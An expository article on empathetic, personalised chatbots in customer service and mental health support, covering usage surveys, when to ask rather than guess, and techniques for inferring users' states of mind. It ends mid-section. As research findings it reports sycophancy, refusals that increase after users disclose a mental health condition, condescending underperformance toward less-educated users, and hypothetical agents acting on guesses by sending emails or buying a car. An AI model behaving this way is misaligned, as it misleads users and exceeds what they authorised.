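# Personalised, empathetic dialogue with language models in customer service and mental health support

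## Empathetic chatbots in customer service and mental health support: background

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in text or speech. Most new ones run on large language models, which compose each reply by predicting text from patterns in a large body of writing. Companies use them to answer customers, and millions of people talk to them about stress, grief or loneliness. In both settings, developers can have the chatbot infer what a user believes, wants and feels, and adapt its replies accordingly.

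Suppose a user types, "I can't keep paying for this and I'm exhausted." If the message reaches a broadband company, a literal reply would be, "You can cancel under Account, then Billing." That is accurate and may be all the customer wanted. A reply based on inferred needs starts from guesses that the price is the problem, that the customer may still want the connection, and that she has little energy left to sort it out. It might be, "I'm sorry, that sounds draining. Would you rather cancel, or see whether a cheaper plan would do?"

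Someone could send the same words to a mental health app, where "this" might mean rent, therapy or a divorce lawyer. A literal reply would offer tips on budgeting and sleep. A reply based on inferred needs might be: "It sounds as if the money and the tiredness are both weighing on you. Is it that you aren't sleeping, or are you finding it hard to go on?" The question matters because "exhausted" can mean a bad week or thoughts of suicide, and the nine-word message doesn't make clear which.

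### The basic terms

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another person believes, wants, intends and feels, and to predict their behaviour from it. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) places it at the core of human social intelligence. A call-centre agent uses it when guessing from a caller's words that the caller wants a smaller bill. Researchers disagree about whether language models have this ability as people do, but a builder can leave that question open and speak of mental-state modelling, in which a system infers a user's beliefs, goals, preferences and feelings and uses them in its replies.

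Personalisation means changing the content or tone of a reply according to what the system knows or infers about the user. Street treats tone and content separately, and the broadband reply changes both, the tone with "that sounds draining" and the content with the cheaper plan. Some of what the system knows may come from a memory profile, a stored summary of what it has learned about one user from earlier conversations. If the profile records that the customer lost her job in March, the guess about price is much more likely to be right.

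Cognitive empathy is understanding how another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. A friend who winces while reading a stressed person's message probably has both. A chatbot may correctly classify the message as a sign of strain, but nobody has shown that it feels strain itself. Its "I'm sorry" is therefore simulated empathy, which is language that expresses understanding and care from a system not known to feel either. Warmth is a looser word for a friendly, caring and validating style, whatever the content.

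Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is easily confused with empathy because the two often sound alike. If the broadband customer added that she was going to stop paying and throw the letters away, a sycophantic reply would praise her for putting herself first. An empathetic one could acknowledge how tired she is and still warn her about late fees and debt collectors. Street points out that a system able to predict how a reply will make someone feel is also better able to please them at the expense of their later interests, and that training on users' ratings may reinforce sycophancy.

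### From ELIZA to language models

People felt understood by chatbots long before any program could model a user. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords and turning them into questions. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions trouble with their mother and is invited to say more about her. A rule of that kind could turn "I'm exhausted" into "How long have you been exhausted?" without the program having any representation of tiredness.

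Users still found ELIZA comforting, which surprised and then alarmed Weizenbaum. His secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should never leave important decisions to computers, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. Later writers called the tendency to read understanding into simple programs the ELIZA effect. It complicates the evaluation of modern systems, because a user's sense of being understood is weak evidence that the system inferred anything correctly.

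For decades afterwards, chatbots ran on scripts. A service bot took the customer through a menu, from "billing" to "cancel my plan", and gave a stock apology when a message fitted no branch. The early mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa worked similarly, using decision trees and rules. Reviews of such programs are mixed but generally find that they reduce depression and distress, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026). One advantage of scripts was that a clinician or manager could read every line before any user did.

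Language models can handle a wider range of messages than chatbots with pre-approved replies. They can respond to more than one part of a user's message, ask which matters more, and continue from the answer. However, no one can approve their replies in advance, because the model generates them only after the user writes. A randomised trial tested this kind of open-ended dialogue with Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot trained on the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy.

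### How the two settings differ

Customer service users usually want a result, such as a refund or a working router, and the conversation is only a means to it. In mental health support, the conversation is often much of what the person came for, so sympathy that would irritate a customer with a broken router might be appropriate. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support. Most had talked about personal worries (77%) or their social lives (58%), and 47% said one reason was that a chatbot was easier to talk to than a real person.

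Customer service and mental health chatbots also differ in who pays for them and how the provider benefits. A company pays for its service chatbot and gains when the chatbot resolves a complaint that staff would otherwise have handled, or when a customer who meant to leave stays. Retaining customers can put the company's interests in conflict with theirs. For example, if the chatbot infers that a customer is exhausted, the company could have it offer her a discount tied to a two-year contract, expecting her to be too tired to read the terms. Street warns that inferred mental states could be used in this way to induce a desire to buy. In mental health, the user, an employer or a health service may pay, but often no one pays directly. Among the Belgian students, 90% used free chatbots. A provider that earns money from subscriptions or attention has some incentive to keep users coming back,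 even when they have become emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on a chatbot for comfort in a way that they find hard to reduce or that displaces other support.

Wrong inferences do more harm in mental health support, though they can also do harm in customer service. Offering a cheaper plan to someone who wanted to cancel wastes a minute, but the harm grows when the system can act on its guesses. Street imagines a system that takes a user's complaints about their boss as a wish to resign and sends the resignation email. In a conversation about distress, the system can fail to notice that a person is thinking of suicide, or it can refer a nurse who is only tired after a night shift to a crisis line and teach her not to mention her tiredness again. A human listener could also go by her face and voice, which are missing from text.

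Most customer service chatbots have staff who can take over a conversation. Passing a conversation from the system to a person or a crisis service is called escalation. Customer service staff need no clinical licence, which is fine for a billing problem but less so when the message also raises a more serious problem. A psychotherapist, by contrast, holds a qualification and is responsible for the care of a particular client. Whether anyone has that responsibility for a chatbot's users depends on the kind of chatbot.

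### Purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

A purpose-built mental health chatbot, such as Woebot, Wysa or Therabot, is designed to provide psychological support, education about symptoms, monitoring or self-help exercises. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is an assistant that people also use for tasks like writing emails and code. Both may use the same sort of language model, but they differ in whether their makers set clinical aims, tested the product against those aims and planned for a crisis. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis in emotional distress are turning to ChatGPT for help, study finds*, consumer systems carry no clinical mandate. Users may not see the difference and can fall into the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a chatbot gives the care a therapist would.

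The distinction is not always clear. Street lists Replika, a companion app, under friendship and romance, while Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, count it among products marketed for mental health support. General-purpose chatbots are the most widely used. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited 276 members of the Belgian public who already used chatbots for mental health, and 87% of them used ChatGPT. Clinical evidence about purpose-built programs is therefore a poor guide to the chatbots most people use.

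### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

The most recent estimate comes from a November 2026 study by Dorit Hadar Shoval of Tel Hai College in Israel and her colleagues. They surveyed 584 Israeli adults who had used a general-purpose AI tool in the past year and found that 29.3% had turned to one at least once for emotional support, coping advice or help with mental health. Among the 66 respondents in severe distress, the share was 47% (about 31 people), but with so small a group, the true figure for similar users could easily be ten points higher or lower. Hadar Shoval stressed that the online panel does not represent Israelis in general.

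Figures from other surveys range from 10% to 49%, largely because their samples differ. Three surveys recruited participants online or probably over-represent keen users of technology: Ueda and colleagues' survey, Stade and colleagues' *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, and Rousmaniere and colleagues' *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) cover US adults as a whole, while RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers adolescents and young adults. Diel and colleagues surveyed patients arriving at a German clinic.

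| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large language models as mental health resources* | US residents with an ongoing mental health condition who had used a language model in the past year | Psychological support, past year | 48.7% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49 from a commercial panel | Mental health concerns, at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
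| Diel and colleagues | 812 psychotherapy outpatients at one university hospital | Consulting a chatbot about mental health, ever | 30.1% |
| Hadar Shoval and colleagues, in The Jerusalem Post | 584 Israeli adult users of general-purpose AI | Emotional support, coping advice or mental health help, at least once | 29.3% |
| *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* | US adults, balanced by age, sex and race | Any use for mental health | 24% |
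| RAND | 1,009 people aged 12–21, nationally representative | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19.2% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, nationally representative | Mental health information, past year | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |

The highest figure and the Israeli figure for severe distress are similar because both cover AI users in poor mental health. Diel and colleagues' patients were also unwell, but many may never have used a chatbot for anything, and those who had not used one for mental health were on average nine years older than those who had.

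Ueda and colleagues' figure of 35% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 10%, especially because theirs counts weekly use and Pew's counts any use. The age limit explains part of the gap. Their invitation also said the survey was about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of respondents had seen a professional at some point. Ueda and colleagues warn against reading the result as a national estimate. Stade and colleagues went further and corrected for the likely excess of technology adopters in their sample, which lowered their estimate from 24% of US adults to roughly 5% to 6%, or 13 to 17 million people.

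Pew's figure is a share of all adults, 51% of whom do not use chatbots, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on the same research, so about one in five chatbot users has sought emotional support from one. It seems reasonable for builders to plan on that share, rising to about half among users in serious distress, though the estimate of half rests on small or self-selected samples.

Most of this use is occasional. Two-thirds of the Belgian students used chatbots this way only rarely, and none did so daily. Bernaerts and colleagues also cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025, in which only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Because ChatGPT has so many users, even a small share is a lot of people. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's own data, in which more than a million users showed signs of severe distress.

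Use is also growing. RAND's figure for young people was 13.1% a year earlier and is now nearly as high as the 19.8% who received professional counselling. Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63% had told no one, so there was often nobody else to notice a bad answer. Among the adults in KFF's poll who had asked about mental health, 58% did not follow up with a professional.

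Users mostly report being satisfied. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the journal article behind RAND's figures, reports that 92% found the advice helpful, although only 25% found it very helpful. It notes that chatbots' tendency to flatter may account for some of the approval. But of the 197 German patients who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and two-thirds of those who had done so found it unhelpful.

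## Deciding whether a system should infer what users believe and want

Whoever builds a chatbot has to decide how far it should go beyond the user's words. Street makes a case for going beyond them that rests on four premises:

1. Users state their needs incompletely.
2. A language model can infer much of what they leave out.
3. The system can turn that inference into a better reply.
4. The better reply serves the user.

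Street's main example is the request "Help me file my tax return". The user may want to find a tax adviser, complete a self-assessment or learn how filing works, and a model that can tell which of these the user wants can skip the other two. Similarly, a system might become more sympathetic when a user seems distressed, simplify an explanation for a beginner, or leave out what an expert already knows. Street also thinks that inferring what each user believes and wants could partly offset training on human ratings, which generalises from thousands of people and tends to make replies uniform. She doesn't conclude that every system should make these inferences, and she raises most of the objections herself.

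Users often state their needs incompletely. A customer who writes "my internet is down again" may not add that she has an online job interview at three. But a system doesn't need to infer everything a user leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a new argument.

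Users also leave some things out on purpose. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories and had them judge 215 of these inferences. For instance, a request for help with a sick-leave email might suggest that the writer feels pressure to work while ill. Participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or because it was right and they didn't want the system to know it. People who share their chat histories with researchers are probably less guarded than most, so discomfort may be more common than this small study suggests. It seems safer for a system to infer what a request means than to infer what sort of person sent it.

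### Guesses that lead to actions

Models misread people, and the harm is greatest when they can act on the mistake, as with the resignation email in the previous section. In another of Street's examples, a user talks about badly wanting an expensive new car, and the system buys it, although the user would have preferred to open a savings account.

A wrong guess does little harm until the system acts on it, however accurate models are (the next section gives the measurements). Suppose the chatbot had replied to the complaint about the boss with, "It sounds as if you've had enough. Are you thinking of leaving, or do you want help sorting out this project?" The user could easily correct a wrong guess. This objection is therefore much stronger against acting on a guess without checking it with the user than against making one.

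A system that is unsure what a user wants can often take a smaller action. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings mentioned in it. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. Similarly, a chatbot can draft a resignation email without sending it.

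### Whether knowing more improves the reply

Even a correct inference may not lead to a better reply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared replies that drew on stored memories of a user with replies that did not. Annotators preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. The share preferring memory fell to 34.6% when the researchers told the model to personalise aggressively, and rose to 43.3% when they told it to be conservative. Preference is only one measure of quality, but adding a memory profile may not make users like the replies more.

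A more serious problem is that two users can ask the same question and get answers of different quality. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. All three models were less accurate on the misconceptions when the biography described someone who was less educated or a non-native speaker of English, and accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, and some of the questions it refused were ones it had answered correctly for other users. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending, and some mocked their English.

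Those models are now old, and the researchers concede that the biographies they generated were partly caricatures. Later work found a similar problem with emotions. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as what Kevin is most likely to feel on receiving an unexpected promotion. They first removed nine of the 42 questions because the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background. Then they stored a profile of the user in the model's memory, in either a privileged or a disadvantaged version. The user isn't Kevin, so the profile should make no difference. In 11 of the 15 models it changed the score significantly, usually for the worse. Five of them show the range:

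| Model | Correct with no profile | With a privileged user | With a disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Fang and colleagues stress that several of the stronger models understood emotions better for privileged users. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, that gap was under three points, while adding any profile lowered scores by at least ten. Irrelevant personal information seems to distract these models as well as bias them. Training two small models on 500 examples of ignoring such information narrowed the gap, though both then followed instructions slightly less well.

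Reading a model's replies may not reveal how stored facts about the user have affected it. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that facts such as age, occupation or disability changed the reasoning that four models gave for their answers, even when the answers were fluent and plausible. Disclosing a mental health condition can also make models less willing to help with ordinary tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding such a disclosure to a user's biography tended to make models refuse harmful requests more often, but several also refused harmless ones more often.

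However, equal treatment doesn't require identical replies. *Who's Asking?* (2025) sensibly allows a system to fit the wording and complexity of an answer to the user, but not to change the facts. A builder can test for this by sending the same question with many different profiles and comparing the answers. Switching off the memory profile wouldn't remove the problem, because models also pick up hints about a user's background from the wording of a message and adjust their replies. Users may not know this is happening, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns, whereas someone can at least inspect an inference that the system writes down.

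### Whether the reply serves the user

A reply can please users without helping them achieve their goals. Street imagines a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. In mental health support, the equivalent might be someone who wants to keep their friends but likes hearing that every quarrel was the friends' fault. The section on accuracy reports how often models flatter users in this way.

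Predicting how a reply will make someone feel can also help a system tell people things they would rather not hear. If it predicts that a warning about debt will make a customer stop reading, it can word the warning more gently instead of omitting it. One test of whether a system serves its users comes from Anthropic, which considers their reliance on it acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires a further inference about what users would think after reflecting, which is harder to check than whether they wanted a refund. It also leaves room for paternalism. A system should sometimes thwart a wish it has inferred correctly, as Street says of a wish to harm someone, but few cases are so clear.

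The risk of manipulation is the hardest objection to answer, because it grows as inference becomes more accurate. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews evidence that models can infer a writer's age, education and income bracket from text, and that their inferences improve as a conversation goes on. Nguyen warns that models with better theory of mind could extract beliefs and tendencies from seemingly innocuous conversations, which would help people run scams or misinformation campaigns. Street adds that users will find it hard to notice, and therefore to object, when a system leaves out a fact or exploits their feelings.

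A system that infers what customers want differs from a salesperson who does the same, because customers can see the salesperson and usually know what he wants. The best safeguard is to limit what the system may do with an inference. The ChatGPT users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were generally comfortable with the provider using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. Most of them would accept a company inferring that they are exhausted in order to shorten its instructions, but not in order to time a sales offer.

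### Goals, knowledge and feelings

The case for inferring what users want is strongest when the system is inferring the goal of a task, especially in customer service. A broadband company offers a limited number of options, and its records help the system guess which one a customer wants. For example, a customer with an overdue bill is more likely to want a payment plan. Customers also find out quickly if the system has guessed wrong. In mental health support, the goal is often less settled. Someone who writes about a break-up may not know whether they want advice or company, so there may be no fixed goal to infer. Asking "Would you like ideas, or would you rather just talk?" will usually work better than guessing.

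A system can reasonably infer what a user knows when the evidence comes from the conversation itself. A customer who has already restarted the router and changed its channel doesn't need to hear how to switch it on. Level of education and first language are much poorer evidence, and they misled the models in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment. Mistakes in customer service usually do little harm, since people say when an explanation is too technical. They can be more serious in mental health support. A user who writes fluently about "dissociating" may have learned the word from short videos and misunderstood it, and a system that takes her for an expert will leave out the explanation she needs.

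The two settings differ most over feelings. A customer with a wrong charge on her bill is probably annoyed, but she wants the refund, and one sentence of acknowledgement is enough. The system gains little from inferring her mood in more detail, and a company would need that detail to exploit her mood. In mental health support, how the person feels is often the subject of the conversation, so a system that ignored it would be of little use. But missing a sign of danger may do great harm, and feelings also change fastest. Street points out that a system aligned with someone's state of mind can quickly become misaligned again. It would therefore be sensible to infer feelings tentatively, state the guess so that the user can correct it, and keep most of them out of the memory profile, since a note such as "anxious and tearful" may be wrong by the next morning.

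### Asking instead of guessing

The main alternative to inferring what a user wants is to ask. Asking shows the user what the system is unsure about and lets her decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support people's control over their own affairs, gives models credit for asking when crucial information is missing, and deducts four of the ten points if the question misses the most important gap. But questions take time and patience, so a builder needs a way to decide when one is worth asking.

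We can return to the broadband customer with made-up numbers. She writes, "I can't keep paying for this." The model estimates a 60% chance she wants to cancel, a 30% chance she wants a payment plan and a 10% chance she is only complaining. A wrong action causes her 10 units of trouble, and a question causes her 1. If the system cancels her contract, it will be wrong 40% of the time, causing her 4 units of trouble on average (0.4 × 10). A question causes 1, assuming her answer settles the matter, so the system should ask.

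More generally, let *p* be the probability that the best guess is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *Q* the cost of a question. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, so the system should act without asking only when that is less than *Q*, which means when *p* is greater than 1 − *Q*/*W*. With the numbers above, the threshold is 90%. It moves a long way as the costs change:

| Illustrative case | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of a question | Act without asking above |
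|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a help page that she can ignore | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Changing her plan | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Ending a contract that she can't get back | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Changing her plan when she is upset and has already answered several questions | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The most likely guess doesn't always lead to the best action. If the customer wants to cancel and the system offers a payment plan, she can say no, so the loss from that mistake might be only 2. The average loss from offering the plan would then be 1.4 (0.7 × 2), far less than from cancelling, even though she is half as likely to want the plan. Asking her what she wants still has a slightly lower average loss. These have to be the customer's losses, however, because a company that counts its own lost revenue will find reasons to offer the payment plan every time.

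Horvitz worked out a version of this calculation for LookOut. The program estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and compared it with two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked the user between the two, and went ahead above the upper one. The thresholds could change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Users could also set the thresholds themselves, and a chatbot could offer the same option.

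A system can use a language model to estimate the value of asking a particular question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might mean and give each possibility a weight. The model then simulated the user's answer to a question and estimated how much it would improve the result. The system asked the question only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighed the burden of asking and answering. This rules out questions whose answers might be interesting but would not affect the result.

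The researchers tested the method on cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than a system that always asked. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, asking often added nothing when the user could correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a builder can't rely on more reasoning to make a model check its assumptions. Language models played the users in both tests, so the results are weak evidence about people, particularly people in distress.

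When a wrong assumption is easy to correct, the system can state it and carry on. OpenAI's (2025) published rules for its models give the example of a user who asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. The same rules require the model to ask for confirmation before taking a step that the request doesn't clearly imply. For the broadband customer, that would mean explaining both cancellation and the payment plan in one message and changing nothing until she chooses.

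Repeated questions are harder to justify, because each answer leaves less to learn. Suppose the customer replies "I don't know, I just can't afford it", and this raises the system's confidence in a payment plan to 85%. Acting now has an expected loss of 1.5. If a second question would raise confidence to 95%, it would reduce that loss by 1, so it breaks even if the burden of answering is still 1, as originally assumed. For someone exhausted or in tears, that burden might be 2 or 3, and she may stop answering or feel that she is filling in a form. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) builds a limit on interaction into training, studying how much of what users leave out a model can recover within it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) tells its model to ask one concise question, not to repeat an earlier one,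 and not to ask for anything the system can look up. These simpler instructions suit a distressed user well.

A question about suicide is different because a wrong guess can do so much harm. If wrongly assuming that someone is safe does 1,000 units of harm and asking does 5, even to a weary user, the system should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure that the person is safe. If a distressed user will answer only one or two questions, the system should drop questions about tone and preferences first.

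## Inferring beliefs, goals and feelings from a conversation

To decide whether to ask or act, a system needs an estimate of how likely each possible meaning is. The examples so far assumed these probabilities, but in practice the system has to infer them from the conversation, which may contain little evidence. Suppose a student tells a support chatbot that her flatmate has stopped paying his share of the rent. The chatbot suggests the university's housing office, and she replies, "It's fine, I'll deal with it myself."

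The user may mean exactly what she says. She may also feel that the suggestion missed the point and be withdrawing from the conversation, or she may have decided that nobody can help. Her words fit all three readings, so a good method should keep them open and adjust how likely it considers each one as she writes more.

### Writing notes before the reply

The simplest method is to prompt the model twice, first to describe the user's state of mind and then to reply in light of that description. This needs no training, and the builder can read the description afterwards.

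The notes need headings. A common choice is the belief-desire-intention scheme, which Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, applied to conversations between people dividing up camping supplies. A camper's desire is the item she wants most, her belief is what she thinks the other camper wants, and her intention is what she is trying to do with a remark, such as describe a need or build rapport. The scheme has no heading for feelings, which a support chatbot can't do without. Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, add emotion, knowledge and trust in the other speaker. Trust matters here because "I'll deal with it myself" may be a comment on the chatbot's advice. Careful notes on the student might look like this:

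| Heading | Note | Confidence | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Wants the rent paid | High, because she raised it | She writes mostly about losing a friend |
| Belief | Thinks the housing office can't help | Low, because she gave no reason | She mentions having tried it |
| Intention | Wants to close the subject | Medium | She brings the rent up again |
| Emotion | Irritated or discouraged | Low | She names a feeling |
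| Knowledge | May not know whether she owes his share | Low | She describes the lease |
| Trust | Lower since the suggestion | Low | She asks for another idea |

Such notes seem to help, although most of the evidence comes from simulations. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested the two-prompt method on Sotopia, in which two language models act out scenes such as friends camping with only one blanket. Another model scores how fully the speakers achieved their goals (0 to 10) and how the conversation affected their relationship (−5 to 5). With notes, Llama 3.1 8B's goal score rose from 6.11 to 6.67 and its relationship score from 0.27 to 1.20. Qwen2.5 7B's goal score barely changed, but its relationship score rose from 2.07 to 2.47.

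*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test closer to a chatbot's work. It contains 390 cases in which a user asks for the wrong thing because of a mistaken belief. In one, a programmer sees an error message, assumes a package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Each model either answered directly or first inferred the user's belief and background and then answered in the same response. The researchers repeated the version with inference after adding five or ten turns of earlier conversation. The table shows solution quality scores for four of the six models, averaged over the test's four subjects.

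| Model | Direct answer | Notes first | Notes and five earlier turns | Notes and ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 53.3 | 62.1 |

Writing notes raised these scores by 5 to 13 points. The content of the notes seems to matter, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step, and giving a model a different user's beliefs and background made solutions worse than giving it none. But earlier conversation helped more than the notes did. Ruan and colleagues didn't test direct answers with the earlier turns included, so notes may add less once a model has ten turns to read.

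Every user in this test was mistaken about something, which favours a prompt that tells the model to look for hidden beliefs. The test can't show how often such a prompt would lead the model to find mistakes that aren't there. Similarly, a support chatbot told to look for hidden distress may see it in people who are fine. Still, mistaken requests are common. In real conversations with coding assistants, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions incomplete or incorrect, and the assistants noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

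### Training a model to write better notes

A builder can also train the model to write notes that lead to better conversations. Hwang and colleagues' method, ToMAgent, does this with look-ahead, which means simulating how a conversation would continue after each possible reply:

1. Start with a scene, the two speakers' goals and at most four turns of their conversation.
2. Have the model write two sets of notes on what the speakers believe, want, intend, feel and know, then two possible replies for each set.
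3. Simulate up to four more turns after each reply, with another model as the partner.
4. Have a third model score how far each speaker reached their goal, and average the two scores.
5. Keep the notes and replies that average at least 9 out of 10, or the best pair if none does.
6. Train the model to write those notes from the conversation, and those replies from the conversation and the notes.

On the same Sotopia scenes, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's goal score from 6.67 to 7.48 and its relationship score from 1.20 to 2.37. Training on the replies without the notes raised the goal score only to 6.88. In these tests, each model talked to a copy of itself. When a trained 7B model talked to untrained partners of different sizes on the harder scenes, its goal score rose clearly with two of the four partners and changed little with the other two.

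ToMAgent selects notes because they are useful, whether or not they are true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't try to recover one correct account of what a person thinks. The choice of goal therefore matters a great deal. If a support chatbot's simulated goal were to get the user to accept a referral, training might favour the note "reluctant, needs persuading" over "hurt by the suggestion". The trained 3B model wrote more notes about intentions and fewer about emotions than the untrained one, and some of its failures came from ignoring the partner's preferences. Averaging both speakers' scores gives some protection, but only if the simulated user's goal resembles what real users want. The training also adds no information about the student, so the model's notes on her should be as tentative as before.

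*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works around the lack of true answers by simulating users whose states are known. Each user's state includes values and circumstances, which change slowly, and mood and current concerns, which change quickly. The simulator updates the state at every turn and uses it to write the user's message. An assistant that can see the state then writes a reply, and a second model is trained to produce that reply from the conversation alone. If a simulated student said "It's fine" after deciding that nobody could help, the training reply would address that belief, even though the message doesn't reveal it.

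This training raised three small models' scores for following users' preferences by 27 to 41 percentage points. The Qwen and Llama models also improved on all three theory-of-mind tasks, but OLMo improved on one and got worse on the other two. Another problem is that when the same words can come from several mental states, the model learns how often each state occurs in the simulator. If simulated users who write "It's fine" are usually hiding distress, the trained model will expect distress from real users who write it. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their simulated states do not measure anyone's mind.

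### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. These may contain information about the speakers that wouldn't appear in the model's notes. Jafari and colleagues tried to extract this information from three small Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and then to change it.

Their simpler tool was a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations labelled with the right answer:

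*ŷ* = softmax(*W h*(*S*) + *b*)

Here *S* is the conversation and *h*(*S*) is the list of activations at its final token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the weights *W* and offsets *b*, which turn these activations into a score for each possible label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, *ŷ*, that add up to one. For the student, the labels might be "wants to handle it", "feels misunderstood" and "has given up".

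The second tool, LatentQA, uses another language model as a decoder. As the original model processes the conversation, it produces activations for every token. The decoder receives these activations along with a question in plain English, such as "How much priority does the assistant and the user assign to different items?" Training on labelled conversations teaches the decoder to answer from the activations. The decoder has far more information than the probe, which uses only the final token's activations.

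Both tools were tested on 100 negotiations over food, water and firewood, where the task was to infer each speaker's order of priorities. The best decoder got both speakers right in 46% of the conversations, and the best linear probe in 5%. Three items can be ranked in six ways, so guessing would get one speaker right about 17% of the time and both about 3%. The probe was barely better than guessing. The best decoder got one speaker right in 62% of the conversations and the other in 70%.

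The decoder usually did best with activations from the middle layers. It did much better on a second set of negotiations, where it had to recover the prices that buyers and sellers had in mind. Its best estimates there closely followed the real prices (R² of 0.96 for sellers and 0.98 for buyers). But a price is easier to recover than a motive because speakers sometimes state their price outright.

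The decoder's answers were also inconsistent. On one test, it correctly answered all the questions about the same piece of information at most 25.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people. On another, the 8B model's decoder correctly identified all of the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions in 15.2% of cases. People did so in only 43.8%, so some of the difficulty must come from the conversations themselves.

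Jafari and colleagues then used the decoder to steer replies. They chose a target answer for the decoder, such as that the assistant believes water is a high priority for the user, and measured how far the decoder's actual answer was from the target. They used this error to adjust the original model's internal representation, and the adjusted model generated the next remark. Three larger models judged whether the adjusted or unadjusted model's remark was closer to what the human negotiator had written.

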